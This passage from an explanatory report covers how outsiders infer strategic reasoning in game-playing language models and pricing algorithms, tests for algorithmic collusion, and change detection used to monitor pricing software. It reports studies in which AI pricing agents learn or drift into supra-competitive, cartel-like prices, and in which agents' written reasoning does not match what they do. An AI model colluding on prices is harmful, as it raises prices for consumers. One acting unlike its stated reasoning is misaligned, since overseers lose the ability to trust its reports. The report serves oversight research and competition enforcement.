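The same researchers used rock-paper-scissors to test whether players adjust to how deeply an opponent reasons. The ideal strategy is to play at random, but *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* points out that people are bad at this, so there are patterns to exploit. A level-0 opponent tends to repeat the moves it has made most often. A level-1 opponent expects others to do this and plays to beat them, and a level-2 opponent can also anticipate a level-1 player. Players faced one opponent per block of 40 rounds.

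Two of the candidate models describe a player that reasons about its opponent's depth of reasoning, or level. In CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), the player starts unsure of its opponent's level. After each round, it shifts belief towards the levels that best predicted the opponent's move. It combines the predictions of all the levels, weighted by those beliefs, and usually plays the best reply to the combined prediction.

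The k-ToM family starts from the frequency-tracking 0-ToM player. A 1-ToM player assumes that it faces one of these and works out what it has learned, and higher orders allow for several possible depths. In the version that Sohail and colleagues fitted, the player keeps a rough measure of confidence in each depth instead of calculating probabilities by Bayes' rule. (The two scales differ by one: tracking an opponent's frequencies is level 1 in CHASE and order 0 in k-ToM.)

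GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every opponent, and only its scores rose as the opponents became deeper. People's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell much more. When the researchers fitted CHASE to GPT-5's moves, the model's estimated depth was most often exactly one step above its opponent's, at all three opponent levels. People and DeepSeek adapted clearly only to the level-0 opponent.

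These estimates of depth need some caution. The researchers set aside 45% of rounds because CHASE found no dominant belief in them, and players who adapted correctly more often did not score reliably higher in any group. k-ToM was the best model of GPT-5's moves, but CHASE gave those moves about the same probability and ranked lower because it has five parameters and k-ToM has three.

DeepSeek's label also changed with the game. Without the prompt, it was labeled a reinforcement learner in the inspection game and a CHASE player, the most elaborate type on the list, in rock-paper-scissors. With the prompt, it was labeled a fictitious player in both, which is a more elaborate type than before in the inspection game but a less elaborate one in rock-paper-scissors. An overseer could not assume that a label from a test game would apply in a market.

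### When different rules produce the same moves

Some reactive players cannot be distinguished from forecasters by their moves. Experience-weighted attraction, a family of models used for rock-paper-scissors, describes a player that learns from the payoffs it received and, to some degree, from the payoffs its other options would have earned. In the hide-and-seek game, a player that learns equally from both cannot be distinguished from a forecaster.

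If a forecaster assigns probability P to the hider being on the Left, it values searching Left at 2P − 1, since it wins 1 if the hider is there and loses 1 otherwise. When the hider is on the Left, fictitious play raises P by η(1 − P), which raises the value of Left by 2η(1 − P). A payoff learner with the same value V = 2P − 1 raises V by η(1 − V) = 2η(1 − P), because Left earned or would have earned 1. The two updates also match when the hider is on the Right. If both players start with the same values and choose moves from them by the same rule, they will always behave identically, though only one of them makes a forecast.

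This version of the imitation argument needs no enormous table. It also applies outside the laboratory, because a seller that knows its demand can often work out what another price would have earned. A fit that favours fictitious play over simple reinforcement learning therefore shows that the player uses more information than the payoffs it received, but not that it predicts anything.

Researchers can also misread a departure from simple reinforcement learning. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, 46 people played rock-paper-scissors. They repeated a winning move only 26% of the time, whereas chance would give 33% and reinforcement learning predicts a higher rate than chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the players were modelling their opponent. But they had fixed the numbers of wins, losses and draws in advance, and a habit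 of changing moves would produce the same figure.

Economists found long before language models that it is hard to identify a player's learning rule from its moves. In *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, Feltovich (2000) found that reinforcement-based and belief-based models made qualitatively similar predictions. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) tested four standard methods for identifying learning rules on data from simulated players whose rules were known. All four had difficulty telling the rules apart. Salmon's follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, concluded that the usual tests have little power to reject a wrong model. Its experiment also suggested that people change their decision rule as they play, which no single fixed equation can capture.

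Salmon's simulation is a *model-recovery test*. The analyst simulates players that follow each candidate rule, fits all the rules to each simulated player's moves, and counts how often the rule that generated the moves fits best. If simulated reactive players are often classified as anticipating, a real player with that label may well be reactive too. The simulations should use the same opponents and number of rounds as the real data, because rules that can be told apart over 10,000 rounds may be indistinguishable over 150.

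*Parameter recovery* is a weaker test, which checks whether fitting a model to its own simulated data returns the parameters that produced them. Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent parameter recovery for the winning models in rock-paper-scissors. That makes the estimated depths easier to trust if the winning model is right, but it does not show how often a different kind of player would have made the same model win. Even parameter recovery can fail. In *Recoverability of parameters from learning models*, James and Reagle (2013) studied learning models in bidding tasks. For all but a handful of parameter combinations in one task, a statistical test would have rejected the parameters that generated the data.

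### Testing whether any candidate is right

Comparing candidate models always identifies a best one, even when all of them are wrong. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) instead tests a single model without comparing it to others. For each round, the model gives a probability for every move. A program uses those probabilities to generate many imaginary sequences of moves, then scores both these and the real sequence, for example by how probable each move was compared with the likeliest one. If the real sequence scores very differently from the imaginary ones, the program rejects the model. This resembles the simulation check that exposed the DeepSeek result, except that the program keeps the real history and checks at each point whether the observed move was plausible.

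The program's ability to reject wrong models depends on the score it uses. In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 rounds each, the program was often close to 100% accurate on players that chose from a random sequence of probabilities. But a score based only on how often each move occurred overall failed to reject wrong models, because different random players used each move about equally often in the long run. An overseer who checked only a pricing model's average price could likewise fail to reject a wrong account of how it sets prices.

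With players that adapt to their partners, the program usually accepted correct models, but it also accepted many wrong ones. Some of these players followed decision trees whose branches depend on the partner's past moves. If the partner's play never reached a branch, a model that was wrong only about that branch passed. Accuracy improved considerably when Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replaced the partner with one that moved at random and so explored more branches. Random play was still not enough for some neural-network players, partly because their move probabilities differed very slightly from the model's.

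### Opponents with known beliefs

Researchers who build the opponent can check a player's beliefs about it directly. Xie and colleagues did this in their hide-and-seek experiments by using k-ToM programs as opponents. In every round, the software records what the opponent expects the player to do and how likely the opponent is to choose each side. The researchers could therefore separately score the player's payoff, its prediction of the opponent's next move, and its report of what the opponent believed.

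The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded games labelled with the best move. Before training, the model lost to a 2-ToM opponent by about 14 points on average in either role, over matches of 50 rounds worth one point each. Afterwards it won by 2.3 points as seeker and lost by 1.2 as hider. A version trained to write out its opponent's strategy and predicted next move before choosing also improved in both roles. When asked what its opponent believed, this version was typically off by about 13 percentage points, while answering 50% every time would have been off by about 10. The belief test covered only six short matches, but it suggests that better play came from something other than better tracking of beliefs.

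Improvement against one opponent may also fail to carry over to others. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored +38 as seeker and +33 as hider against a win-stay/lose-shift player, roughly zero against the 2-ToM player, and −9 and −18 against GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. It may have learned to exploit one simple habit. Written predictions are also an unreliable guide. After a separate training run that rewarded accurate probabilities, the model's stated prediction, best reply and final move agreed more than 99% of the time, but its predictions were worse than a constant guess.

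GPT-5.4 was also better at using an opponent's belief than at inferring it. From the history alone, its reports of the opponent's belief were off by about 16 points, compared with 11 for a constant guess. In another test, on the same 54 decisions from six matches, it chose the best move 36 times when given its own estimate and 52 times when given the true belief. It also chose better with true beliefs than with beliefs shuffled in from other matches, so the improvement came from the content of the beliefs and not merely from being given a number. When GPT-5.4 received the opponent's exact update rules, it calculated the probability of the next move almost perfectly. It struggled to infer the opponent's beliefs from moves without knowing those rules, as a deployed system must do with most of its rivals.

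### Games that give each depth its own move

Changing the game can also reduce ambiguity. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, require a game in which every depth of reasoning, up to some limit, leads to a different move. A depth-0 player does not think about its opponent, and each deeper player makes the best reply to a player one step shallower.

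In many familiar games, players reasoning at different depths can make the same move. In a common negotiation game, two players claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims add up to more than it holds. Suppose there are five apples and a depth-0 player claims three. A depth-1 player claims the remaining two, and a depth-2 player claims three again, so an observer cannot tell depth 0 from depth 2. In rock-paper-scissors, the moves repeat every three depths. If depth 0 plays rock, then depth 1 plays paper, depth 2 plays scissors, and depth 3 plays rock again.

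Zhang and Sarkar adapted a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A depth-0 player asks for 70, the maximum. A depth-1 player asks for 68 and earns 92 against a depth-0 player, a depth-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at depth 10. The request reveals a player's depth if the player reasons this way. But a player could also make the right request at every depth from 1 to 10 by asking for 2 less than its opponent usually does, without considering why the opponent chose that amount.

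The researchers also built a five-player game in which a player cannot find the right answers (20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on) by subtracting the same number at each step.

Four models played four such games. When told the opponent's depth, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the exact right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it worked out each best reply correctly but stopped one step short.

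When the models instead had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves, accuracy ranged from 80% or more in the request game to below 3% in a bargaining game, even with the least noisy histories. A player's apparent depth therefore depends on what it can learn about its opponent as well as how far it can reason.

Moves can also fail to show reasoning that took place. At depth 10, the models identified the opponent almost exactly in their written reasoning, but in 64 of 80 trials of the request game they asked for 70 when the right answer was 50. An observer who saw only the request would have put them at depth 0.

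### Applying the method to a deployed system

Sohail and colleagues knew the payoffs, wrote the opponents' rules and could run up to 100 nearly identical copies of a model through the same inspection game. An authority watching a pricing algorithm usually has only one system with one history. The company may also retrain that system at any time, so a rule that fitted last year's prices may no longer describe it.

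Unknown payoffs are perhaps the hardest problem. The equations for the inspection game predict a player's choice from its belief by comparing P with one half, a threshold that depends on the payoffs. Suppose an employer inspects 60% of the time and the employee keeps shirking. An analyst who trusts the published payoffs would conclude that the employee underestimates inspections, but the employee may instead receive a private bonus for shirking. Similarly, to fit a belief-based rule to a seller, an analyst must estimate the seller's costs and how its customers respond to prices. Any error in those estimates can make the seller appear to hold a false belief about its rivals.

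The opponents also limit what an observer can learn. *Theory of Mind*, an earlier paper on the k-ToM models, argues that depth of reasoning can be assessed only when each side's actions affect the other. If a seller is too small for its rivals to notice, it has no reason to think about what they expect of it, and its prices will suggest shallow reasoning however sophisticated its software is. An analyst can learn more from two large sellers that watch each other closely, but their prices may still stabilize for long stretches in which every candidate rule predicts the same thing.

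The laboratory checks still apply. An analyst can include reactive rules that learn from the payoffs of options not taken, run a recovery test with the real number of price changes, and reject any rule that cannot reproduce the market's behaviour when it runs from its own history. As Xie and colleagues note, fitting models compares accounts of behaviour and need not identify the computation inside the system. First-order anticipation is harder to support this way than anticipation of one's own influence, because a reactive learner that uses the payoffs of options not taken can duplicate fictitious play exactly. That learner has no counterpart to the κ term in influence play, so evidence that a seller allows for its own effect on rivals would count for somewhat more, although a simple habit tied to the seller's own last price could still produce the same evidence.

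The most informative part of a market record is probably the period just after a rival changes its behaviour for its own reasons, such as by replacing its pricing software. Like the random partner in Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's experiments, the change may bring out responses that never appeared in ordinary play. The analyst can fit each rule to the months before the change and see which one predicts the system's first responses afterwards.

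## Do pricing algorithms keep prices high because they expect retaliation?

Algorithms that learn to set prices often settle on supra-competitive prices, which are higher than they would be if each seller maximised its own current profit. The prices may stay high because any cut would start a price war, or because the algorithms never learned that cutting prices is profitable. To find out why, economists can use forced deviations in simulated markets, whereas an analyst of a live market usually has to wait for a seller to change its behaviour.

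### How Q-learning sets a price

Most of these experiments use *Q-learning*, the method behind the basic trading algorithms that Goldstein describes. The computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed it in 1989. The algorithm's table has one row for each state, meaning the situation it is in, and one column for each price it can charge. The cell Q(s, p) holds its estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging price p in state s. After each period, the algorithm updates only the cell it has just used:

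Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α is the learning rate, π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, s′ is the state that followed, and the last term is the highest value in that state's row. The discount factor δ sets how much the next period's profit counts compared with this period's.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the table's current estimate for a price cut is 6.00. The cut earns 0.36. If it leads to a state whose best cell is worth 6.20, the estimate rises to 6.04. If the rival responds with low prices and the best cell in the next state is worth only 5.80, the estimate falls to 5.98. Retaliation therefore lowers the estimate for a price cut, although the equation includes no forecast of the rival's price.

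*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies two of these algorithms in a market for similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If each seller maximised its own current profit, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92. The algorithms could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave each algorithm 225 states and 3,375 cells. At first they chose prices at random, and they did so less often over time. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

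The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, average profit ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High profits alone don't show what causes them. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output and so raised prices, but the effect was even larger when the algorithms had no memory or gave no weight to future profits, and the threat of retaliation can't deter such algorithms. Calvano and colleagues found the opposite. When they lowered δ, the weight on future profits, to 0.35, the profit measure dropped to 16%, and algorithms without memory also priced close to the competitive level. High prices required both memory and enough weight on future profits,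 as they would if the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

### Reading a forced deviation

To test for retaliation directly, the researchers waited until the algorithms had finished learning, then forced one to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period. After that period, the algorithm set its own prices again. On average over 1,000 sessions, the rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm that had been forced to cut its price made less profit overall than it would have without the cut.

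The table works through one such path. Both sellers start at 1.78, a common settled price in the experiment. The cheater cuts to 1.60, close to its most profitable price for one period. When a rival cut from 1.78 by any amount, the other algorithm typically dropped to about 1.54 and the cheater priced just above it, so period 2 follows the experiment. The climb back is illustrative. With 1,000 potential customers, a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells

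1,000 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1)

units, and it earns p − 1 on each.

| Period | Cheater's price | Rival's price | Cheater's profit | Change from no cut | Discounted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 323 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 355 | +32 | +32 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 248 | −75 | −71 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 279 | −44 | −39 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 296 | −27 | −24 |
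| 5 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 312 | −11 | −9 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 323 | 0 | 0 |

To find out whether the price cut was profitable, the analyst compares each period's profit with the 323 that the cheater would have earned by staying at 1.78. The differences, each multiplied by 0.95 for every period of delay, add up to a loss of 111, or 1.7% of all discounted future profit. The average loss in the experiment was 3–4%. If the rival had stayed at 1.78 throughout, the cheater would have gained 32. Even with the price war, the cut would have been profitable for a seller that valued the next period's profit at less than about 35% of this period's.

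The rival's response is harder to interpret than the cheater's loss. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that a matching price cut may be only the selfish, competitive reply. In this example, the price that maximises the rival's current profit against 1.60 is about 1.53, so dropping to 1.54 costs it almost nothing. But a selfish seller would not have charged 1.78 in the first place, when cutting to 1.60 would have earned it 32 more. Dorner suggests treating such restraint as a possible sign of collusion when costly punishment is absent, but a failure to learn would look the same.

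One solution is to compare how much the rival changes its price with how much a seller maximising current profit would. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculate that such a seller in this market would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts. The rival in the table lowered its price by 0.24 after a cut of 0.18, which is 1.33 per unit. Tran and Yu measured 1.30 for Q-learners in their own version of the experiment, which is also well above the 0.29 to 0.44 range.

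Calvano and colleagues also found that after small price cuts, both prices fell below the price the experimenters had imposed. A system simply drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do this.

Punishment can follow different price paths. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), Q-learners could see whether demand was high or low before setting prices. After a deviation, their prices dropped quickly, stayed low for a long time and then jumped back. Moderately patient algorithms also learned to charge less when demand was high, which reduced the gain from undercutting. When only one seller could see demand, the other responded to these low prices as deviations, and price wars followed. An authority that looked only for a sharp drop and gradual recovery could therefore miss some punishments and mistake a response to demand for punishment.

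### Genuine and spurious collusion

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) reported that Q-learners could settle on high prices even when they had no memory or maximized only current profit. These algorithms had nothing to gain from keeping prices high, but had failed to learn that undercutting would be more profitable. In response, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, called this *spurious collusion* and distinguished it from *genuine collusion*, in which expected retaliation keeps prices high.

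They traced the difference to how the algorithms explore. Asker and colleagues had used "optimistic" starting values, which fill the table with estimates higher than any price can earn. Each time the algorithm tries a price, it earns less than estimated, lowers that estimate and moves on to another price with a higher one. Exploration stops once the estimates fall to realistic levels. But an algorithm may have tried a low price while its rival was also charging little, and it won't correct the resulting low estimate unless it tries that price again. With random exploration, it keeps retrying prices with low estimates and can correct those estimates if the prices have become profitable.

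The 2023 experiment compared random exploration with optimistic starting values in a market where two sellers offered the same product at a cost of 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Algorithms without memory that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with optimistic starting values settled well above cost. The same happened when the algorithms could remember the last prices but gave almost no weight to future profits. When algorithms with memory and random exploration gave future profits a lot of weight, they did reach high prices, earning more than 80% of monopoly profits.

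Forced price cuts distinguished the cases, because the patient, randomly exploring algorithms punished them and the optimistic ones without memory or patience did not. An algorithm without memory cannot punish a cut once it has stopped learning, because it does not take the rival's last price into account. An outsider watching only the settled prices could not have seen the difference, since it came from numbers in the table before the first sale.

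Banchio and Mantegazza described a related mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), which studied algorithms playing a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When both algorithms defect, each quickly lowers its estimate of the value of defecting until cooperation looks better. Because each one's payoff depends on the other's choice, their estimates can become linked, and they can switch to cooperation at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and emphasise that it depends little on monitoring. The coupling requires limited random exploration and an algorithm that updates one estimate at a time.

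### Faster learning, weaker evidence

Q-learning is slow. At mid-range settings, the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed every hour. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. One neural network estimates how profitable any price would be after any pair of past prices, and another learns which price to charge. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the algorithms learn faster. Some pairs of algorithms reached high prices supported by punishment in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices.

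The result was less reliable than with Q-learning. Profits averaged about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and one-period deviations were unprofitable in only 36% of the cases tested. Even that figure overstates how often retaliation was the reason, because a price cut can also be unprofitable when the price is already so low that there is little to gain. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of deviations were unprofitable. A deviation test is therefore informative only when prices are high.

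Many of the profitable deviations earned very little. At the end of training, the median gain was 0.003% when averaged over 100 periods, or about 0.3% of one period's profit. Classifying such a case as undeterred depends on a difference that a real firm might not notice. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, which reached high prices faster than any other method in these experiments. It got more than 80% of the way to monopoly profits in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did, without any retaliation.

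### High prices that the test can miss

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learners can keep charging a high price without ever learning what a cut would earn. Suppose every entry in the sellers' Q-tables starts at zero and all the sellers happen to choose the same high price throughout the exploration period. The estimated value of that price rises while the estimates for other prices stay at zero, so every seller keeps charging it when exploration ends. The price stays high without retaliation because no seller tries to undercut it.

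The proof shows that this can happen but not how often. With two sellers and 15 prices, the minimum probability it guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625, because it counts only one path to the high price. The same argument shows that sellers can also lock in the competitive price. Ignorance of this kind probably doesn't explain the high prices in the 2020 experiment, because in the setting studied most closely, the algorithms visited each cell about 20 times through random exploration alone. But exploring with real customers costs firms money, which gives them a reason to stop early. Chica and colleagues warn that tests for punishment can miss prices kept high in this way.

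Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, describe a different problem. Their two sellers care only about current profit, but each considers the possibility that its rival's price depends on its own. Each seller fits a straight line, r = a + bp, to past prices, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. With the demand curve used in their simulations, a seller that trusts its line charges

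(1 + 0.7a) / (2(1 − 0.7b)).

A seller that believes its rival will charge 0.77 regardless of what it does (a = 0.77, b = 0) also charges 0.77, the competitive price. One that believes its rival will match any price exactly (a = 0, b = 1) charges 1.67, the cartel price. Sometimes the sellers' random price changes coincide, and both begin to believe that their rival follows them. They raise their prices, and because the two prices rise together, the belief strengthens. Once prices reach the cartel level, this feedback stops, and independent random changes weaken the apparent link between the two prices. The sellers then undercut each other until prices return to the competitive level.

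These sellers show second-order anticipation, since each chooses its price by predicting how its rival will respond. The prediction is wrong, and neither seller has a strategy for punishing the other, although the decline could look like punishment on a price chart. So prices can be high because of anticipation even when no retaliation would follow a price cut.

Fast reactive rules can also raise prices. Cho and Williams cite a 2023 study by Brown and MacKay in which differences in how often firms reprice, or in their ability to commit to a rule, lead to collusive outcomes. With the same demand curve, suppose one seller sets its price p once a week, while the other's software immediately sets the most profitable reply, 0.5 + 0.35p. The slower seller knows that the software will answer any cut with a cut of its own, so it does best to charge 0.89, and the software then charges 0.81. Both prices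 are above the competitive 0.77. If the software simply matched every price, the slower seller would charge the full cartel price of 1.67.

In this example, the seller that anticipates may be a person with a spreadsheet, while the algorithm only reacts. If an experimenter forced the slower seller to cut its price by 0.10, the algorithm would cut its own by 0.035, because that is the most profitable reply. This is exactly the competitive response, so a test for a larger cut would detect no punishment.

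### Language models as sellers

Firms can also have a language model set their prices, without training it for the particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had such models repeatedly set prices against one another. Prices rose above the competitive level under various wordings of the instructions, though by different amounts. They also did so when the products differed in quality and when demand varied at random. To look for punishment, the researchers examined how each firm's price related to its rival's previous price, read the models' written reasoning and restarted models with altered plans.

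Their agents were mostly alike, but competing firms may use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested mixed groups using DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in their instructions. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. A patient agent and a short-sighted one charged 10% more, and two agents with unequal access to past prices charged 7% more. The increase was only 2% against a Q-learner that had stopped learning and 8% against one that was still learning.

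Other differences mattered less. A larger and a smaller version of the model still charged 21% more, with the larger leading and the smaller following. Adding sellers had an uneven effect. Three patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more.

These figures suggest that coordination is harder in mixed markets, but they don't show that retaliation has weakened. An agent instructed to ignore the future will charge less regardless of how its rival would respond, which could account for part of the fall from 22% to 10%. Keppo and colleagues deliberately measured prices instead of the reasons for them, arguing that high prices are what harm consumers. That is a good reason to track prices, but an authority choosing a remedy also needs to know why they are high.

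Tran and Yu tested the cause by copying a simulated market in the middle of play. In one copy they forced an agent to cut its price by 10%, and in the other they let it continue. Both copies used the same random draws, so apart from some residual noise, any difference came from the cut. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival and then paired each resulting agent with a copy of itself:

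- An agent trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high. It did not respond when its copy cut, so the cut paid.
- An agent trained against a rival that kept undercutting learned to match price cuts. In the run examined most closely, it followed a 10% cut in full, and large cuts lost money. Only four of nine training runs produced this result.

Both pairs earned 96% of the extra profit that a cartel would bring, so an observer could not tell from profits which pair would retaliate. The agent trained against the copying rival falls between genuine and spurious collusion. It learned to keep prices high because price cuts had led to retaliation during training, and it still did so against a partner that would never retaliate.

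Tran and Yu prompted nine models to set prices without further training, and only one punished price cuts. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what it would do. When the researchers re-ran the set-up from Fish and colleagues with GPT-5.2, the model matched a 10% price cut almost exactly, but only two of the eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

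Tran and Yu also multiplied all the money amounts by ten. A seller that understands the market should then charge ten times as much. Qwen agents trained against copies of themselves had learned to charge their cost plus half a unit. At the original scale, this was close to the competitive markup of 0.47 and looked like sensible competition. After the change, they still added only half a unit, so their prices were far too low. They had learned a fixed habit that ignored their rivals, which was not visible in their original prices or profits.

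### Does learned retaliation count as anticipation?

The 2020 experiment gives some reason to think they do. The cheating algorithm lowered its own price as soon as it regained control, even though the rival's last price was still high. Calvano and colleagues remark that it must be "anticipating the punishment", since it would otherwise have had no reason to lower its price. The algorithm's table also gives price cuts a low value because the rival's responses made earlier cuts unprofitable. If those responses stopped for long enough and the algorithm kept exploring, it would learn to cut its price.

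The argument against this explanation is that the algorithm never predicts what its rival will charge. The prices just after a forced cut are one of its 225 states, and it chooses the price with the highest value recorded for that state. It would choose the same way whatever the states represented. Its knowledge also transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20% before gradually recovering. An algorithm that could forecast only one rival might also do badly with a new one, but the drop does not suggest a general understanding that undercutting provokes retaliation. Calvano and colleagues also note in their 2023 paper that the algorithms from the earlier experiment learned to punish price increases, even though a firm loses nothing when its rival raises its price.

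By the definitions used here, a Q-learner that retaliates is reactive. A forced deviation can show that retaliation protects a high price, but not that any seller predicted the retaliation. A better test of prediction would be to announce that one seller will be unable to change its price next week. A Q-learner whose states contain only past prices cannot take the announcement into account, but a language model could. If it cut its price immediately, that would be much better evidence of anticipation.

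### Who could force a deviation in a live market?

A firm already in the market can most easily run the experiment lawfully. Sellers can normally cut their own prices without permission, although predatory pricing laws restrict dominant firms that sell below cost. Competition authorities do not ordinarily set prices, so an authority would need the firm's cooperation or a specific legal power. A real price cut would also affect customers.

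American law permits tacit collusion partly because a workable remedy is hard to devise. In a 1988 opinion that Dorner quotes, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. When software sets the prices, an engineer can at least remove rivals' past prices from its inputs. The 2023 experiment suggests that this would lower prices if the algorithm explores at random, but not necessarily if it began with optimistic estimates.

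Calvano and colleagues propose that agencies and courts subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. This avoids experimenting on real customers, but because learned coordination depends heavily on the particular partner, an authority would need every major seller's algorithm in its current trained state, along with the recent prices each one uses. Language models run by outside companies would be harder to copy faithfully. When Tran and Yu ran two identical copies without forcing any deviation, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, compared with only 23–45% for models reached through OpenAI's service. This inconsistency adds noise without favouring either result, so an authority testing such a model would have to repeat each deviation many times.

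## Can an outsider date the moment an algorithm's behaviour changed?

An authority that cannot force a price cut can still watch for when a seller starts to behave differently. Knowing the date lets it identify the system's first responses under the new behaviour and compare the seller with others that did not change.

### How change detection works

A detector starts from a baseline, which is the seller's behaviour over a period when the analyst believes nothing changed. It then keeps a running score of how far new observations depart from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The best-known score is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. To detect a fall in some quantity x, the analyst updates the score S after each observation:

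S ← max(0, S + (μ − k) − x)

Here μ is the baseline average and k is an allowance that keeps small dips from adding to the score. The score never drops below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm.

Suppose a petrol station has taken 64 minutes on average to respond to a rival's price change, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes in its weekly averages. To detect a fall of 10 minutes, the analyst sets k to half that amount and the threshold to 40. The station installs pricing software at the start of week 5.

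| Week | Response time (minutes) | Change before the floor at zero (59 − time) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | −11 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 66 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | +4 | 4 |
| 6 | 49 | +10 | 14 |
| 7 | 60 | −1 | 13 |
| 8 | 52 | +7 | 20 |
| 9 | 45 | +14 | 34 |
| 10 | 57 | +2 | 36 |
| 11 | 50 | +9 | 45 |
| 12 | 53 | +6 | 51 |

The alarm comes in week 11, the seventh week of the new behaviour. No single week stands out, since even the fastest is less than two standard deviations below the baseline. To date the change, the analyst finds the last week with a score of zero, week 4, and places the change just after it. This estimate happens to be correct, but with different noise it could be wrong by several weeks.

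A threshold of 30 would have raised the alarm in week 9, and a threshold of 50 in week 12, but lower thresholds produce more false alarms. If the weeks are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 30 gives a false alarm about every 119 weeks and detects a 10-minute fall after about 6 weeks. A threshold of 40 gives a false alarm about every 338 weeks and takes about 8 weeks to detect the fall, and a threshold of 50 gives one about every 938 weeks and takes about 10. Each extra two weeks of delay nearly triples the time between false alarms, although an authority watching thousands of stations would still get some every week. Real response times also drift with the seasons, which makes false alarms more common than these estimates.

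CUSUM is designed to monitor a seller as the data arrive. An analyst who already has the whole record can use a *Quandt likelihood ratio test*, which checks every week as a possible break. For each week, it fits separate averages before and after the break and calculates an F-statistic, which is larger the more the two averages improve on the fit of a single one. In the example, a break after week 4 gives an F-statistic of 13.6, compared with 9.4 for a break one week earlier and 9.3 for one a week later. Because the test selects the highest F-statistic from many weeks, the threshold for significance is higher than usual. In a long series, it is about 8.7 at the 5% level, compared with 3.8 if the analyst had named the week in advance.

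### Inferring who uses pricing software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the main study to apply this method to pricing software. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the competition authority, and the study uses these reports to track prices at about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. Trade publications suggested that AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public record of which stations used it. Even the suppliers' role was unclear. A trade magazine wrote that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been on sale in Germany since summer 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021, working-paper version).

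The researchers therefore inferred adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four, list the markers in a summary that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to shocks in the price of crude oil
- the response to changes in the local weather

For each marker at each station, the researchers took the week with the highest F-statistic as the best candidate for a break. They classified a station as an adopter if the best candidates for at least two of its four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this rule, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017.

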